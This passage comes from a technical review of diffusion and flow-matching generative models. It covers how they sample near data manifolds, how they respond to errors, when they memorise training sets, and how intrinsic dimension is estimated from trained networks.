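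φ(u) + ‖u − x_t/t‖² / (2σ), with σ = (1 − t)/t,

where φ is a convex function determined by the pairing. A formula of this type is a proximal operator. For uniform data on the unit circle and standard Gaussian noise, φ is zero on the disc and infinite outside it, and the formula returns the nearest point on the circle.

They use the clock τ = −log(1 − t), which gives an infinite time range. Under smoothness conditions on φ and the manifold, displacements normal to the manifold at the path's endpoint shrink as exp(−τ), so their exponent is −1. Tangential displacements approach a finite, nonzero limit, so their exponent is 0, though their size can change. On the circle, for example, a sample that starts at radius 2 moves straight in to radius 1, so a tangential displacement of 0.1 shrinks to 0.05 and a radial displacement of 0.1 disappears.

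The theorem describes a single displacement followed by an exact flow, but a learned field makes errors throughout. When these errors are small, their effects add up. By time t, the effect of an error made at time s has shrunk to (1 − t)/(1 − s) of its original size, and summing these effects for a constant error gives the logarithmic term in the flat example.

The exponent of −1 depends on the time variable and the noise schedule. If the noise shrinks as (1 − t)^γ instead of 1 − t, the exponent is −γ. On a flat manifold, with −log σ as the time variable, the normal exponent is −1 for the probability-flow ODE and −2 for the reverse SDE, because the SDE's pull toward the manifold is twice as strong.

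In practice, training finds the optimal pairing only within each batch. Fukumizu and colleagues prove that the resulting flow approaches the ideal one, up to any fixed time before t = 1. Their bound includes a term B^(−1/n), where B is the batch size. This term shrinks as slowly as the similar term in De Bortoli's bound, so the theorem guarantees little for ordinary batches of a few hundred examples.

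The experiments are more informative about trained networks. On two moons, a dataset of two interlocking arcs in the plane, the rescaled eigenvalues of the learned velocity's Jacobian (its matrix of derivatives) approached 0 and −1 near the end. On MNIST at t = 0.98, about 100 eigenvalues were clearly larger than the rest. On CIFAR-10, random changes to the starting noise produced almost the same image, while changes along the network's most sensitive directions altered it slightly. Contraction toward a manifold would produce this CIFAR-10 result, because a random direction is mostly normal to the manifold. With n = 20, only about 8% of its length is tangential. A network that had memorised its training images would also produce almost the same image after random changes, since it would contract in every direction.

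### Stability in a thin tube

To bound how quickly two nearby paths separate, one usually takes the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of the velocity's Jacobian anywhere in space at each time, and integrates it over the run. Stéphanovitch (2026), in *Lipschitz regularity in Flow Matching and Diffusion Models*, proves that this integral is finite for a broad class of densities that fill a convex region. For a curved manifold, the integral can be infinite even when sampling is stable.

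On a flat manifold, the eigenvalue in the normal direction is −1/(1 − t), which is unbounded but negative, so contraction onto the manifold only brings paths together. The difficulty instead comes from regions that samples almost never visit. Stéphanovitch calculates the effect of these regions for uniform data on a sphere, using a schedule with noise of size √(1 − t²). For a circle, when the noise is 0.1, the eigenvalues are as follows.

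| Position | Radial eigenvalue | Tangential eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| One noise width inside the circle | −99 | 11 |
| One noise width outside the circle | −99 | −9 |
| Centre | 4,900 | 4,900 |

The centre determines the worst-case bound, even though fewer than one sample in 10¹⁸ would be within 0.1 of it at this point. As t approaches 1, the eigenvalue at the centre grows as (1 − t)⁻², whose integral is infinite. Within a few noise widths of the circle, the largest eigenvalue grows only as (1 − t)^(−1/2), whose integral is finite. The value just inside the circle is positive because samples move outward there, which spreads neighbours apart. Their separation grows by 11% from radius 0.9 to radius 1.

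Stéphanovitch concludes that stability should be judged only in a tube about as wide as the noise, but presents this as a heuristic and an open problem. The circle example supports this conclusion for the exact field. A learned field could still carry a sample out of the tube, to places where the field's errors are larger. Stéphanovitch notes that the average error can be arbitrarily small at points the exact process visits without being small along the sampler's own path. It is also unknown whether trained fields are as regular as exact ones.

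Cont gives an example of how the training loss can hide such errors. The data follow a Gaussian on a line, and the score has a localised error, either at the centre of the distribution or at position 4, far out in the tail. Cont scaled the two errors to give the same score-matching error, so the tail error had to be 12 times taller. With the tail error, the final positions of noise-free samples were off by 16 times as much, averaged over an evenly spaced grid of starting points. An average over actual samples would show a much smaller contrast, because fewer than 1% of them pass through the tail error. But rare cases matter for off-manifold samples, and a low average loss does not rule them out.

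Cont also reports that a penalty on the velocity's derivatives greatly reduced errors in the tail. In that test the true tail term was zero, so any penalty that shrinks it would have helped. The result does not show that a penalty would help near a manifold, where the exact derivatives are large.

### Which directions errors take

Chandramoorthy and de Clercq (2025), in *When and how can inexact generative models still sample from the data manifold?*, start from an experiment on the two-moons dataset. They computed the score of the noised data numerically and added a large, deterministic error at every sampling step. The samples shifted along the moons but hardly left them.

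Their first explanation is that a very small error changes the density of the samples only where the data density is positive. This argument applies to nearly all smooth generative processes, so it cannot explain why some are more robust than others. It also doesn't rule out samples leaving the support. For example, if a smooth density on the interval from 0 to 1 shifts by a tiny amount, to first order it changes only inside the interval, even though some samples now lie outside.

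Their second explanation is about individual sampling paths. At each step, the Jacobian of the sampler's update stretches, shrinks or turns a small displacement. Multiplying these Jacobians along a path gives a matrix J for the whole run. The eigenvectors of JJᵀ with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which earlier errors remain largest at the final sample. Chandramoorthy and de Clercq call them finite-time Lyapunov vectors. One can compute the leading ones without forming J, by multiplying a few directions by the Jacobian at each step and then making them orthogonal again.

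A model has the alignment property if its n leading Lyapunov vectors are orthogonal to the score of the data distribution at the edge of the support. For data on a thin manifold, this means the vectors are tangent to the manifold. In the flat example, J keeps displacements along the line at a finite size and shrinks vertical ones to zero, so the leading vector points along the line and the flow is aligned.

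Chandramoorthy and de Clercq also prove sufficient conditions for alignment. Toward the end of sampling, the process must stretch the leading directions, the velocity must be nearly linear along them, and movement in the leading directions must barely affect velocity in the others, or the reverse. They track the score through each step of the process. Stretching a density by some factor divides the score in that direction by the same factor, while compression multiplies it. The score therefore shrinks along the leading directions and can become very large across them. They also argue that a small change to an aligned process leaves it nearly aligned, so a learned model can be nearly aligned too.

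### Tests on diffusion models and flows

Chandramoorthy and de Clercq trained a diffusion model on MNIST and computed Lyapunov vectors for its samples. Adding the first vector to a generated digit changed its shape but left it recognisable, while adding the 100th at the same strength produced artefacts. The Lyapunov exponents showed a small gap near the 20th, close to earlier estimates of MNIST's dimension. Fukumizu and colleagues found a gap near 100, using the Jacobian at a single time in a different model. The two counts need not agree because the methods and models differ, but the difference means neither count is a reliable measure of dimension by itself.

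Chandramoorthy and de Clercq perturbed a pretrained CIFAR-10 diffusion model at every step. With perturbations of up to 1 per component, the images looked no different and had similar likelihoods, about 3.7 bits per dimension. The same held for noise-free sampling. However, neither appearance nor likelihood measures distance to the manifold. In Pidstrigach's test, an error of the same size turned nearly all samples white. That error pushed every pixel in the same direction at every step, while Chandramoorthy and de Clercq specify only the size of theirs.

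Flow matching was less robust to errors than the diffusion model. Chandramoorthy and de Clercq trained small networks to carry samples from a ring of eight Gaussians to the two moons, using three kinds of flow. All three flows reproduced the moons accurately. The researchers then added errors of size 0.5 and 1 to the velocity.

| Model | Samples after adding errors | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, with or without noise | stayed on the moons | strongest |
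| Flow with optimal-transport pairing | stayed closer than the plain flow's | best of the three flows |
| Stochastic interpolant | stayed closer than the plain flow's | weaker |
| Plain flow matching | left the moons | weaker |

A stochastic interpolant is a flow that uses curved paths between noise and data. The alignment column is based on the angle between the leading Lyapunov vector and the score of the data at 40,000 points. Small displacements also grew along some flow paths, which had a positive leading Lyapunov exponent, but this never happened with diffusion.

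The starting distribution probably does not explain the difference in robustness. A standard Gaussian gave similar results, and on a flat manifold the exact normal pull is the same for any starting distribution. Sampling noise does not explain the difference either, since the diffusion model was just as robust without noise.

Two features of the comparison may explain much of the gap. The diffusion model used a numerically computed score, whose pull toward the moons is nearly exact, while the flows used trained networks with limited slopes. In the flat example, a velocity error of 1 leaves a displacement of 0.15 when the slope is limited to 10 and none when the slope is exact. The diffusion test also added errors to the score, while the flow test added them to the velocity. At low noise, a constant velocity error of size e corresponds to a score error of about e/σ, so the errors in the flow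 test were larger near the end of sampling. A fair test would use trained networks for both and add the same error to their denoisers.

### Different flows to the same distribution

Different flows can carry the same noise to the same data but respond differently to errors. Suppose one flow approaches the line y = 0 at the usual rate, while another moves all samples onto it by t = 0.5 and then has zero velocity everywhere. Without errors, both give perfect samples, so no test of those samples could distinguish the flows. A constant vertical error e in the velocity has no effect on the first flow's final samples, but moves every sample of the second e/2 off the line.

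The second flow also shows that alignment doesn't prevent off-manifold samples. Its leading Lyapunov vector points along the line, as alignment requires, but late errors still push its samples off the manifold. This can happen because Lyapunov vectors describe displacements that have passed through the whole run, while a late error passes through only the last part. Chandramoorthy and de Clercq set aside errors in the last few steps, which they consider insignificant for long-run growth rates. That is reasonable for diffusion models and ordinary flow matching, whose exact fields contract most strongly at the end, but not for every flow.

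As they acknowledge, their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails them may still be robust. The stochastic interpolant may be an example, since its samples stayed about as close to the moons as those of the optimal-transport flow, despite weaker alignment. A more direct way to check a trained model is to add errors of a known size at different times and measure how far the final samples move in the normal directions.

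## Which support a model learns from a finite training set

A network learns from N training examples, not from the data distribution itself. The denoising loss is an average over those examples, so the function that minimises it exactly is the denoiser of the training set,

D(x; σ) = Σ wᵢ yᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖²/(2σ²)),

where the yᵢ are the examples and the weights sum to one. When σ is much smaller than the distance between neighbouring examples, almost all of the weight goes to the nearest one, so the support of a perfectly trained model is just the training set. Real models do produce new images, which by Pidstrigach's theorem requires an error that grows without bound as the noise vanishes. The puzzle is why such a large error moves samples along the manifold instead of off it.

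### What a memorising model gets right

George and Macris (2026), in *Asymptotic Learning Curves for Diffusion Models with Random Features Score*, compare the training-set score with the exact score for data on a flat manifold. If a small amount of noise σz moves an example yᵢ, the training-set score at the new point is about −z/σ, which points back to yᵢ. The normal part of this score is exactly right because every example lies on the same flat surface, and only the tangential part is wrong. A model that memorises its training set therefore has no off-manifold error, but it fails to cover the rest of the manifold.

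George and Macris also calculate when memorisation begins in a random-feature network, where the first layer's weights are random and fixed and only the second layer is trained. They generate data by mapping n-dimensional Gaussian codes into d dimensions with a random linear map, optionally followed by a nonlinear function. Their formulas apply in the limit where n, d, N and the number of features grow in fixed proportion, and assume a separate network for each noise level.

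They examined the case of ten training examples per ambient dimension and little noise. With fewer features than examples, the training and test errors agreed, so the network generalised, although its score was still inaccurate in the directions normal to the manifold. When the number of features reached the number of examples, the training error fell and the score error rose sharply. With more features, the network memorised the training data. If the manifold's dimension was small compared with the ambient dimension, the score error also fell again, because the score improved in the many normal directions by more than it worsened in the few tangential ones. The average score error can therefore fall while the samples become copies of training examples.

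For flat manifolds, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grew roughly in proportion to n. The advantage of a small n began to disappear when George and Macris added a slight bend that contributed 5% of the data's variance. In their model, the curved part of the data acts like Gaussian noise in all d dimensions. A network with a trainable first layer might learn the curved directions, so this result may reflect the limits of random features more than those of diffusion models.

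### Smoothing, then projecting

Shen and colleagues show how a model could cover the manifold more finely than its training examples do. They analyse a sampler that follows the reverse SDE down to a moderate noise level σ₀, then the probability-flow ODE. σ₀ depends on the manifold's reach and is 0.5 for the unit circle.

Above σ₀, fitting the training set closely does no harm. Noise of this size blurs neighbouring examples together, and the KL divergence between the noised data and the noised training set shrinks as 1/N. For uniform data on the circle, it is about 1/N nats. The proof establishes the 1/N rate, but its bound is far too loose to use. The constant in the bound is at least 10¹⁵ for the circle, and for CIFAR-10-sized images a single factor in it, 2^(d/2), is about 10⁴⁶².

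Below σ₀, Shen and colleagues write the denoiser's output as the projection onto the manifold plus an error of length at most ε. The ODE keeps moving the sample toward this output, so the sample's distance from the manifold falls to at most about √2·ε plus a term proportional to σ. The sample also moves along the manifold, by at most order √ε. The whole ODE stage therefore acts as an approximate projection.

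The samples then follow the data distribution blurred by σ₀ and projected back onto the manifold. In the earlier example of a circle with density proportional to exp(cos θ), this reduces the ratio of the highest density to the lowest from 7.4 to about 5.3. Every part of the circle still gets a good share of its probability, which is enough for coverage.

### Rates for the support and the distribution

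The support is easier to learn than the distribution because a smooth surface is predictable between known points. If 100 examples are evenly spaced around the unit circle, neighbours are 0.063 apart, but the straight line joining them is never more than 0.0005 from the circle. Straight lines leave an error proportional to the square of the gap between neighbours. If the manifold has β bounded derivatives, a suitable curved fit reduces the error to the gap raised to the power β. For N examples on an n-dimensional manifold, the gap is about N^(−1/n), so the distance between the fitted and true manifolds is about N^(−β/n).

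Two later steps in the proof weaken the bound. When two surfaces are close, the first step bounds the projection error only by the square root of the distance between them. The second bounds the slide along the manifold only by the square root of the projection error. The table gives the resulting rates for a million examples, n = 10 and β = 8, without constants or logarithmic factors.

| Quantity | Rate | Value |
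|---|---|---|
| Scale at which the training points alone cover the manifold | N^(−1/n) | 0.25 |
| Scale at which the model covers it | N^(−β/(4n)) | 0.06 |
| Largest error in the learned projection | N^(−β/(2n)) | 0.004 |
| Hausdorff distance between the learned and true manifolds | N^(−β/n) | 0.00002 |

Covering the manifold at a scale of 0.06 with training points alone would take about 10¹² points. Shen and colleagues give N^(−1/n) as the best general rate for estimating the whole distribution, which is again 0.25. The model's advantage over the training points depends on a very smooth manifold. At β = 4 both have the same coverage scale, though Shen and colleagues think a better proof might remove some of the loss.

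Strictly, the coverage result applies to an idealised distribution close to the model's. The squared Hellinger distance between the two is about 1/N when training at high noise is accurate. A ball of radius 0.06 on a 10-dimensional manifold has a probability of only about 10⁻¹², so with a million training examples, the model could miss about a million of the 10¹² balls that cover the manifold and still satisfy the theorem. It would still cover nearly all of the balls, whereas at most a million contain a training point.

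The theorem's assumptions about the network are the more serious limitation. At low noise, the network's score must be the gradient of −η/σ², where η satisfies ‖∇η‖² = 2η. This equation and the conditions at the boundary of the region force η to be half the squared distance to some smooth surface. The surface must have dimension n, pass through every training point, and have derivatives below fixed limits. At each training point, its tangent directions must also be within 18° of a rough estimate. The designer must know n and a lower bound on the reach.

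A finite set of points is not such a surface, so these conditions rule out memorisation at low noise before training begins. The theorem shows how well a network with this bias can learn a manifold, but not why an ordinary network would have the bias. Shen and colleagues call this assumption arguably the most important restriction in their framework. The condition on training is milder, allowing score errors of order 1/σ, well within the population-level limit for recovering the support.

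### A bound that copies would satisfy

*Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (Chakraborty, Berthet and Bartlett, 2026) proves a convergence rate for flow matching without requiring a smooth manifold, a smooth data density, or a limit on the velocity network's slope. It assumes that the N training examples are independent and lie in a bounded cube. For an n-dimensional manifold with n above 2, it bounds the Wasserstein distance W₁ between samples and data by about N^(−1/n), with an exponent arbitrarily close to −1/n. Sampling uses an SDE, stops early, and discards samples that lie very far out.

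In the proof, the network approximates the exact velocity field of the training set. As with De Bortoli's bound, a model that only copied its training examples would achieve the same rate, so the result does not explain how a model produces anything new.

The network in the theorem is also unrealistic. Its number of weights is a power of N whose exponent grows with d. For straight-line flow matching on CIFAR-10-sized images with n = 10, the formula gives more than N⁵⁰⁰⁰ weights. The proof assumes that training finds the best of all such networks.

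Chakraborty and colleagues also trained ordinary flow-matching networks on images from BigGAN, which generates each image from 128 numbers. They let either 10 or 100 of these vary and used 1,000 to 10,000 training images. FID was much lower for the 10-dimensional data at every training-set size, and the gap widened slightly with more images. This fits the theory, but the 10-dimensional images are also less varied, which alone could lower FID, and FID does not distinguish new images from copies of training images.

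### Whether training learns the geometry first

Shen and colleagues tested whether networks learn the manifold before they memorise the training data, using rotation matrices in five dimensions, which form a 10-dimensional manifold in a 25-dimensional space. They trained networks on 50 to 1,000 matrices and classed a sample as memorised if its squared distance to the nearest training example was less than half that to the second nearest. The manifold error fell quickly while the memorisation rate was still low. The runs that eventually memorised therefore went through a period in which samples were both new and close to the manifold.

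They also measured how closely the learned score aligned with the direction to the manifold, and found that the alignment improved quickly and then levelled off. This is weaker evidence, because a memorising score also aligns fairly well. Near a training example, its cosine similarity with the direction to the manifold would be about √(15/25), or 0.77, since 15 of the 25 directions are normal to the manifold. For CIFAR-10-sized images and a manifold of dimension n = 20, it would be 0.997, so the measure could hardly detect memorisation.

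Huang and colleagues offer a theory, called collapse and refine, of the order in which a model learns the manifold and the density. Their method trains two networks in sequence. The first trains at a very low noise level σ₁, where the part of the score normal to the manifold dominates, and learns the projection onto the manifold. The second takes the projected point and learns the remaining part of the score, which contains the density, at a higher noise level σ₂.

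In the first stage, the squared error of the projection provably falls exponentially with training time, at a rate proportional to 1/σ₁⁴, until it reaches a floor proportional to σ₁⁴. The first stage contributes an error of order (σ₁/σ₂)⁴ to the second, which is negligible when σ₁ is much smaller than σ₂. The final bound on the Wasserstein distance W₂ shrinks as N^(−1/4), and n and d affect only the factors that multiply this rate.

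The rapid collapse comes largely from the weighting of the loss. The score error is the denoiser's error divided by σ², so the squared score loss weights the squared denoiser error by 1/σ⁴. As σ shrinks, the rate of collapse would grow only as 1/σ² under the variance-weighted loss that Shen and colleagues use in their experiment, and would not grow at all under a plain squared error on the denoiser.

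Several assumptions separate this theory from ordinary training. The first stage trains only the input weights of an infinitely wide two-layer network, and it uses the exact average over the data distribution instead of a finite training set. Huang and colleagues must also assume that any remaining projection error produces a gradient large enough to correct it, which they verify only for flat manifolds. In the second stage, the network fits values of the exact remaining score, which a training set does not supply, so memorisation cannot arise in this theory.

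In a test with data on a 5-dimensional plane in 100 dimensions, the normal error fell sharply during the first stage, while the error along the plane stayed flat until the second stage began. This order is expected because the method trains the two parts separately by design, so the test does not show that a single network trained at all noise levels learns them in the same order.

The method has practical value. On images that combine three handwritten digits, its FID was about half that of a latent diffusion model that used the same networks but trained its autoencoder in the usual way (7.9 against 16.1). On photographs of faces, its FID was slightly worse than that model's without extra regularisation (46.2 against 43.6) and slightly better with it (42.5).

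*Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, a survey from November 2026, goes further than these experiments and concludes that models learn the support first, and learn it well, rather than the density. Theory supports this as a static comparison of how much error each can tolerate, but the evidence that ordinary training follows this order comes mainly from small synthetic examples.

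### Smoothing of the score

A different explanation starts from neural networks' tendency to learn smooth functions. *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis* (Farghly, Potaptchik and colleagues, 2025) represents a trained network as the training-set score averaged over a small neighbourhood of each point. Because the score is the gradient of the log-density, the averaged score is the gradient of the averaged log-density.

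On a flat manifold, the averaging has no effect in the normal direction, because the normal score is proportional to the height above the manifold. Along the manifold, it smooths out the pull toward each training example, so samples can settle between examples. Kernel density estimation instead adds noise to the examples themselves, which spreads samples in every direction, including off the manifold.

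Farghly and colleagues compared score smoothing with kernel density estimation on 100 training images of handwritten 4s, each encoded as a list of 32 numbers. As they smoothed the score more, the samples changed from copies of the training images to new 4s. Kernel density estimation produced much worse images at a similar level of novelty.

Averaging the score also moves samples off a curved manifold. If training points densely cover the unit circle, averaging with a Gaussian of width w moves the samples inward by about w²/2, or 0.005 for w = 0.1. This error doesn't shrink as σ goes to zero. For widths above 0.63, the samples collapse to the centre. Farghly and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they heavily smoothed points on a wavy circle. Their theorem for curved manifolds therefore covers only smoothing that changes the distance to the manifold by at most about 1% of the reach.

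The wavy circle also illustrates Farghly and colleagues' main argument, that a finite training set does not determine a single manifold. The samples followed the waves with little smoothing and a plain circle with more. When they smoothed in chosen directions instead, the same training points produced manifolds of different dimensions, some connected and some in separate pieces. On this view, the network's bias partly determines which support the model learns, especially where examples are sparse. Smoothing can also fill gaps that should stay empty, such as those between separate parts of the data.

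The account does not explain what determines the width and shape of the smoothing in a real network. The theory also describes a sampler that reaches the distribution implied by the averaged score, which practical samplers may not do.

### Early stopping

Training may end before memorisation begins. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, report that Bonnaire and colleagues (2025) and Favero and colleagues (2025) independently found that the time to memorisation grows in proportion to N. They confirmed this with U-Nets, a common type of image network, on subsets of CIFAR-10 with 2,048 to 16,384 images. They defined the start of memorisation as the point where the test loss separates from the training loss.

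The number of steps before memorisation was also inversely proportional to the batch size. Together, the two results mean that, at a fixed learning rate, memorisation begins after about the same number of passes through the training set, whatever its size. A model that sees each of a billion images only a few times would finish training long before memorisation began. It would see an image that appears many times in the collection more often than the rest, so it would probably memorise that image earlier.

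Marion and Wu consider it essentially explained why large models do not copy their training data, but argue that what a model learns before it starts to copy remains an open question. Early stopping alone is not enough to resolve this, because a barely trained network also produces no copies, only noise. Larger networks began to memorise sooner, but before that point they matched the data distribution better than smaller ones. Higher learning rates and smaller batches also improved the best match to the distribution.

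Two of their results complicate the idea that a model moves steadily from learning the manifold's geometry to copying training images. The distance between generated and real images fell, rose and fell again during training. They could not explain the rise, and they did not see it on ImageNet. They also found no meaningful pattern when they checked whether the network learned to denoise at high noise before low noise.

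They also found that FID was nearly the same against training images as against test images, even as the model went from generating new images to copying training images. Both sets come from the same distribution, so samples that closely match the statistics of one also closely match those of the other. An FID curve therefore cannot show when a model stops generalising.

### Network architecture

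Architecture can also prevent a network from reaching the exact minimiser. *Denoising Score Matching in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes Kamb and Ganguli's account, in which each part of the output depends only on a nearby patch of the input, and the same rule applies everywhere in the image. Such a network cannot match its input to a complete training image, but it can match each patch to a different one and so produce combinations that no training image contains. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that denoisers shrink the noise along wave-like patterns that adapt to the shapes in an image.

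If only patches matter, nothing ensures that distant parts of an image fit together, so samples could be realistic locally but lie off the manifold of complete images. This error would differ in kind from the inward shift that smoothing causes.

A theory based only on architecture also has to explain why different models agree. According to *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026), two models trained on separate halves of a moderately large dataset converge to the same model, while on smaller datasets each may memorise its own half. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* adds that models with different architectures and training procedures give nearly the same results from the same starting noise if the sampler adds no further noise. Architecture therefore seems to matter little with enough data, though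 it could matter more when examples are sparse.

### Where the accounts predict different results

Training a model for longer can show whether early stopping or a limit built into the network is preventing memorisation. If the architecture or the number of parameters prevents it, the model should not produce copies of training examples however long it trains. Marion and Wu's U-Nets eventually memorised small training sets, so neither limit was strong enough to prevent it there. If limited capacity alone explained generalisation, larger networks should also generalise worse, but Marion and Wu's larger networks produced better samples before memorisation began.

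These accounts can each be partly true. Marion and Wu suggest that the architecture determines which functions a network can represent, while the training procedure selects one of them. In Farghly and colleagues' terms, the architecture could set the directions of smoothing, and the length of training could set its width.

The accounts also differ on how quickly off-manifold error should fall as the training set grows. Smoothing that is equal in all directions must be about as wide as the gaps between examples to fill them, which leaves an error of about the gap squared. For a million examples and n = 10, this is 0.06, ignoring constants, compared with 0.00002 for the manifold that a network can learn under Shen and colleagues' theorem. If networks only recombine patches, the error might stop falling once every common patch is in the training set.

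A direct test could use a manifold with a known projection, such as the rotation matrices. On a two-dimensional surface, 100 times as many examples make the gaps between them 10 times smaller. Isotropic smoothing would then reduce the off-manifold error about 100-fold, while a method that fully exploited eight derivatives could reduce it 10⁸-fold. To isolate this effect, experimenters would have to stop training each model before it memorises the examples, and keep the remaining noise and the sampler's errors smaller than the error they are measuring.

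## Measurements of geometry in trained models

Nobody knows the exact manifold behind a set of photographs, but researchers can look for signs of one in a trained network. They measure the Jacobian of the network's score, which describes how the score changes when the input moves slightly in each direction.

### The spectrum for a flat Gaussian

Suppose the data follow a Gaussian with variance v in each of n directions and do not vary at all in the other d − n. Noise raises the variances to v + σ² and σ². The score of a Gaussian is minus the displacement from the mean divided by the variance, so the Jacobian has the eigenvalues

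tangent: −1/(v + σ²)

normal: −1/σ²

With v = 1 and σ = 0.1, the eigenvalues are −0.99 and −100. Counting those near −100 gives d − n, and therefore n.

If the data vary more in some directions than in others, the count depends on the noise level. The table shows the eigenvalues multiplied by −σ², so normal directions always give 1.

| Noise level σ | Tangent, variance 1 | Tangent, variance 0.01 | Normal |
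|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.999 | 1 |
| 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 |

A count of tangent directions would probably miss the narrow ones at σ = 0.32, where they are hard to tell from normal directions, but would include them at σ = 0.01.

In *Manifolds, Random Matrices and Spectral Gaps*, Ventura, Achilli and colleagues (2024) derive such spectra for random flat manifolds and divide sampling into three phases. At high noise, no direction stands out. At intermediate noise, the score reflects how much the data vary in each tangent direction. At low noise, it mainly projects samples onto the manifold. They argue that this order protects diffusion models from manifold overfitting, because samples are already distributed correctly along the manifold when the score becomes insensitive to the density.

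They also trained a network on 40-dimensional data in 100 dimensions, with 30 wide directions and 10 narrow ones. The gaps in its spectrum appeared where the theory predicted. The theory gives all 60 normal directions the same value, but the network's values were spread out. The network had learned the normal directions but pulled samples back more strongly in some than in others. For a network trained on MNIST, the spectrum at low noise indicated about 100 dimensions. The gaps at intermediate noise were hard to see for CIFAR-10 and clearer for photographs of faces.

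### Rotation within the manifold

Wenliang and Moran (2023), in *Score-based generative models learn manifold-like structures with constrained mixing*, studied a U-Net trained on MNIST. They generated 128 digits and computed the singular values of the network's Jacobian at five noise levels σ, from 0.77 down to 0.039. Singular values measure how strongly the network responds, even when the Jacobian is not symmetric. They counted a direction toward the dimension if the inverse of its singular value was more than 1.1σ². For a Gaussian, this includes every direction in which the data's standard deviation exceeds about 0.32σ.

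The measured dimension rose and varied more between digits as the noise fell. Even an exact score would show more dimensions at lower noise, because the cut-off falls from 0.24 at the highest noise level to 0.012 at the lowest. The rise therefore does not mean that the manifold itself gains dimensions.

For comparison, Wenliang and Moran trained a variational autoencoder with 100 latent variables and counted how many carried precise information about each image. They found 13 ± 3, well below the dimensions they measured in the score network. (Their appendix gives about 11 for the digit 1 and 18 for the other digits, which would average more than 13.) They conclude that the score model can represent more variation, but the two methods have different cut-offs for what counts as variation, so the gap reflects differences between the methods as well as the models.

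The exact score is a gradient, so its Jacobian is symmetric, and moving a sample along one of the Jacobian's eigenvectors changes the score along the same line. The network behaved this way in normal directions, where its response was opposite to the displacement. In tangent directions, the response often pointed along a different line from the displacement. In one case, a displacement along the outline of a 5 produced a response resembling the outline of a 6. But the tangent displacements and the responses to them covered largely the same set of directions. The learned field therefore rotates samples within the manifold while still projecting them onto it.

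An error of the same size in every direction could produce this pattern. At σ = 0.039, the normal eigenvalue is about −660, so a rotational error of size 10 would turn the response to a normal displacement by less than 1°. The same error between two tangent directions with data variance 1 would turn the response by 84°. Wenliang and Moran speculate that the rotation helps samples mix between digit classes at high noise, but they did not test this.

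### Estimates of dimension

Many older estimators of intrinsic dimension use the distances between neighbouring data points. On an n-dimensional manifold, the number of points within a small radius r grows as rⁿ, so the distances to the nearest few points indicate n. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) applied this method to common datasets in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*. Their estimates were 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, depending on how many neighbours they used. As a check, they generated images by varying only 10 of BigGAN's input numbers, and the estimates were around 10.

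Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, instead use a diffusion model to estimate the manifold's dimension n. They make 4d slightly noisy copies of one image, evaluate the score at each, and collect the score vectors in a matrix. Close to the manifold, the score points almost entirely in normal directions, so about d − n of the matrix's singular values are large. The largest drop between consecutive singular values separates these from the rest. They repeat this for many images and keep the highest estimate of n. The table shows some of their tests on data of known dimension.

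| Data | True dimension | Score method | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve that winds through 100 dimensions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sphere | 50 | 51 | 34–36 |
| Images of squares | 100 | 100 | 34–38 |
| Images of blurred dots | 20 | 21 | 16 |
| Images of blurred dots | 100 | 98 | 35–40 |

Nearest-neighbour estimates were much too low for the 100-dimensional images. The BigGAN check used only 10 dimensions, so it would not have revealed this error. The true dimension of CIFAR-10 or ImageNet could therefore be well above Pope and colleagues' figures. If CIFAR-10 had dimension 150 instead of 20, the number of normal directions would fall only slightly, to about 2,900, but covering the manifold with examples would be far harder.

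Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, avoid choosing a cut-off between singular values. By the small-noise expansion, the log-density of the noised data at a point on the manifold has a slope of about n − d against log σ, and the score s at a single noise level determines that slope. Their estimator, called FLIPD, is

d + σ²(tr ∇s + ‖s‖²).

At the centre of the flat Gaussian, it equals nv/(v + σ²), which approaches n as the noise falls.

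On a mixture of 10-, 80- and 200-dimensional data in 800 dimensions, FLIPD had an average error of 14 but always ranked the points correctly by dimension. The method of Stanczuk and colleagues had an average error of 715 in the same test, because with its recommended settings it gave nearly the ambient dimension for every point. It was far more accurate in the table above, so its accuracy depends heavily on the details of the set-up.

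The published estimates for MNIST differ by more than a factor of ten:

| Method | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (Pope and colleagues) | 7–13 |
| Variational autoencoder (Wenliang and Moran) | about 13 |
| Jacobian spectrum (Ventura and colleagues) | about 100 |
| Score vectors, by digit (Stanczuk and colleagues) | 66–152 |
| FLIPD, fully connected network (Kamkari and colleagues) | about 130 |

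The Lyapunov exponents of another MNIST model had a gap near 20. Stanczuk and colleagues support their higher estimates with autoencoders, whose reconstructions improved little after the codes reached about the estimated number of dimensions.

FLIPD estimates also depend on the network. Kamkari and colleagues estimated a dimension of about 130 for MNIST with a fully connected network. With U-Nets, which generate better images, their automatic choice of noise level failed to give sensible estimates. They recommend using the estimates as a measure of relative complexity. The U-Net estimates had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.88 with the images' PNG file sizes, which supports using them to rank images, although PNG size does not measure dimension.

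### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the answer is that real data have some thickness. Yeats, Jacobson and colleagues (2025), in *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension*, estimate dimension from the denoising loss. Only tangent noise survives a perfect denoiser, so its squared error divided by σ² is n. If the data also have a spread of τ in every normal direction, the minimum becomes

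n + (d − n) τ²/(σ² + τ²).

For CIFAR-10-sized images with n = 20 and σ = 0.01, a spread of 0.002 adds 117 to the estimate. Real images could easily have this much sensor noise.

Yeats and colleagues also applied their method and FLIPD to cat images they generated with Stable Diffusion 3.5. The model's compressed image space has 16,384 dimensions. At low noise, the estimated dimension was most of that number, and at high noise it fell to about zero. A dimension estimate for photographs therefore means little unless the noise level is reported with it.

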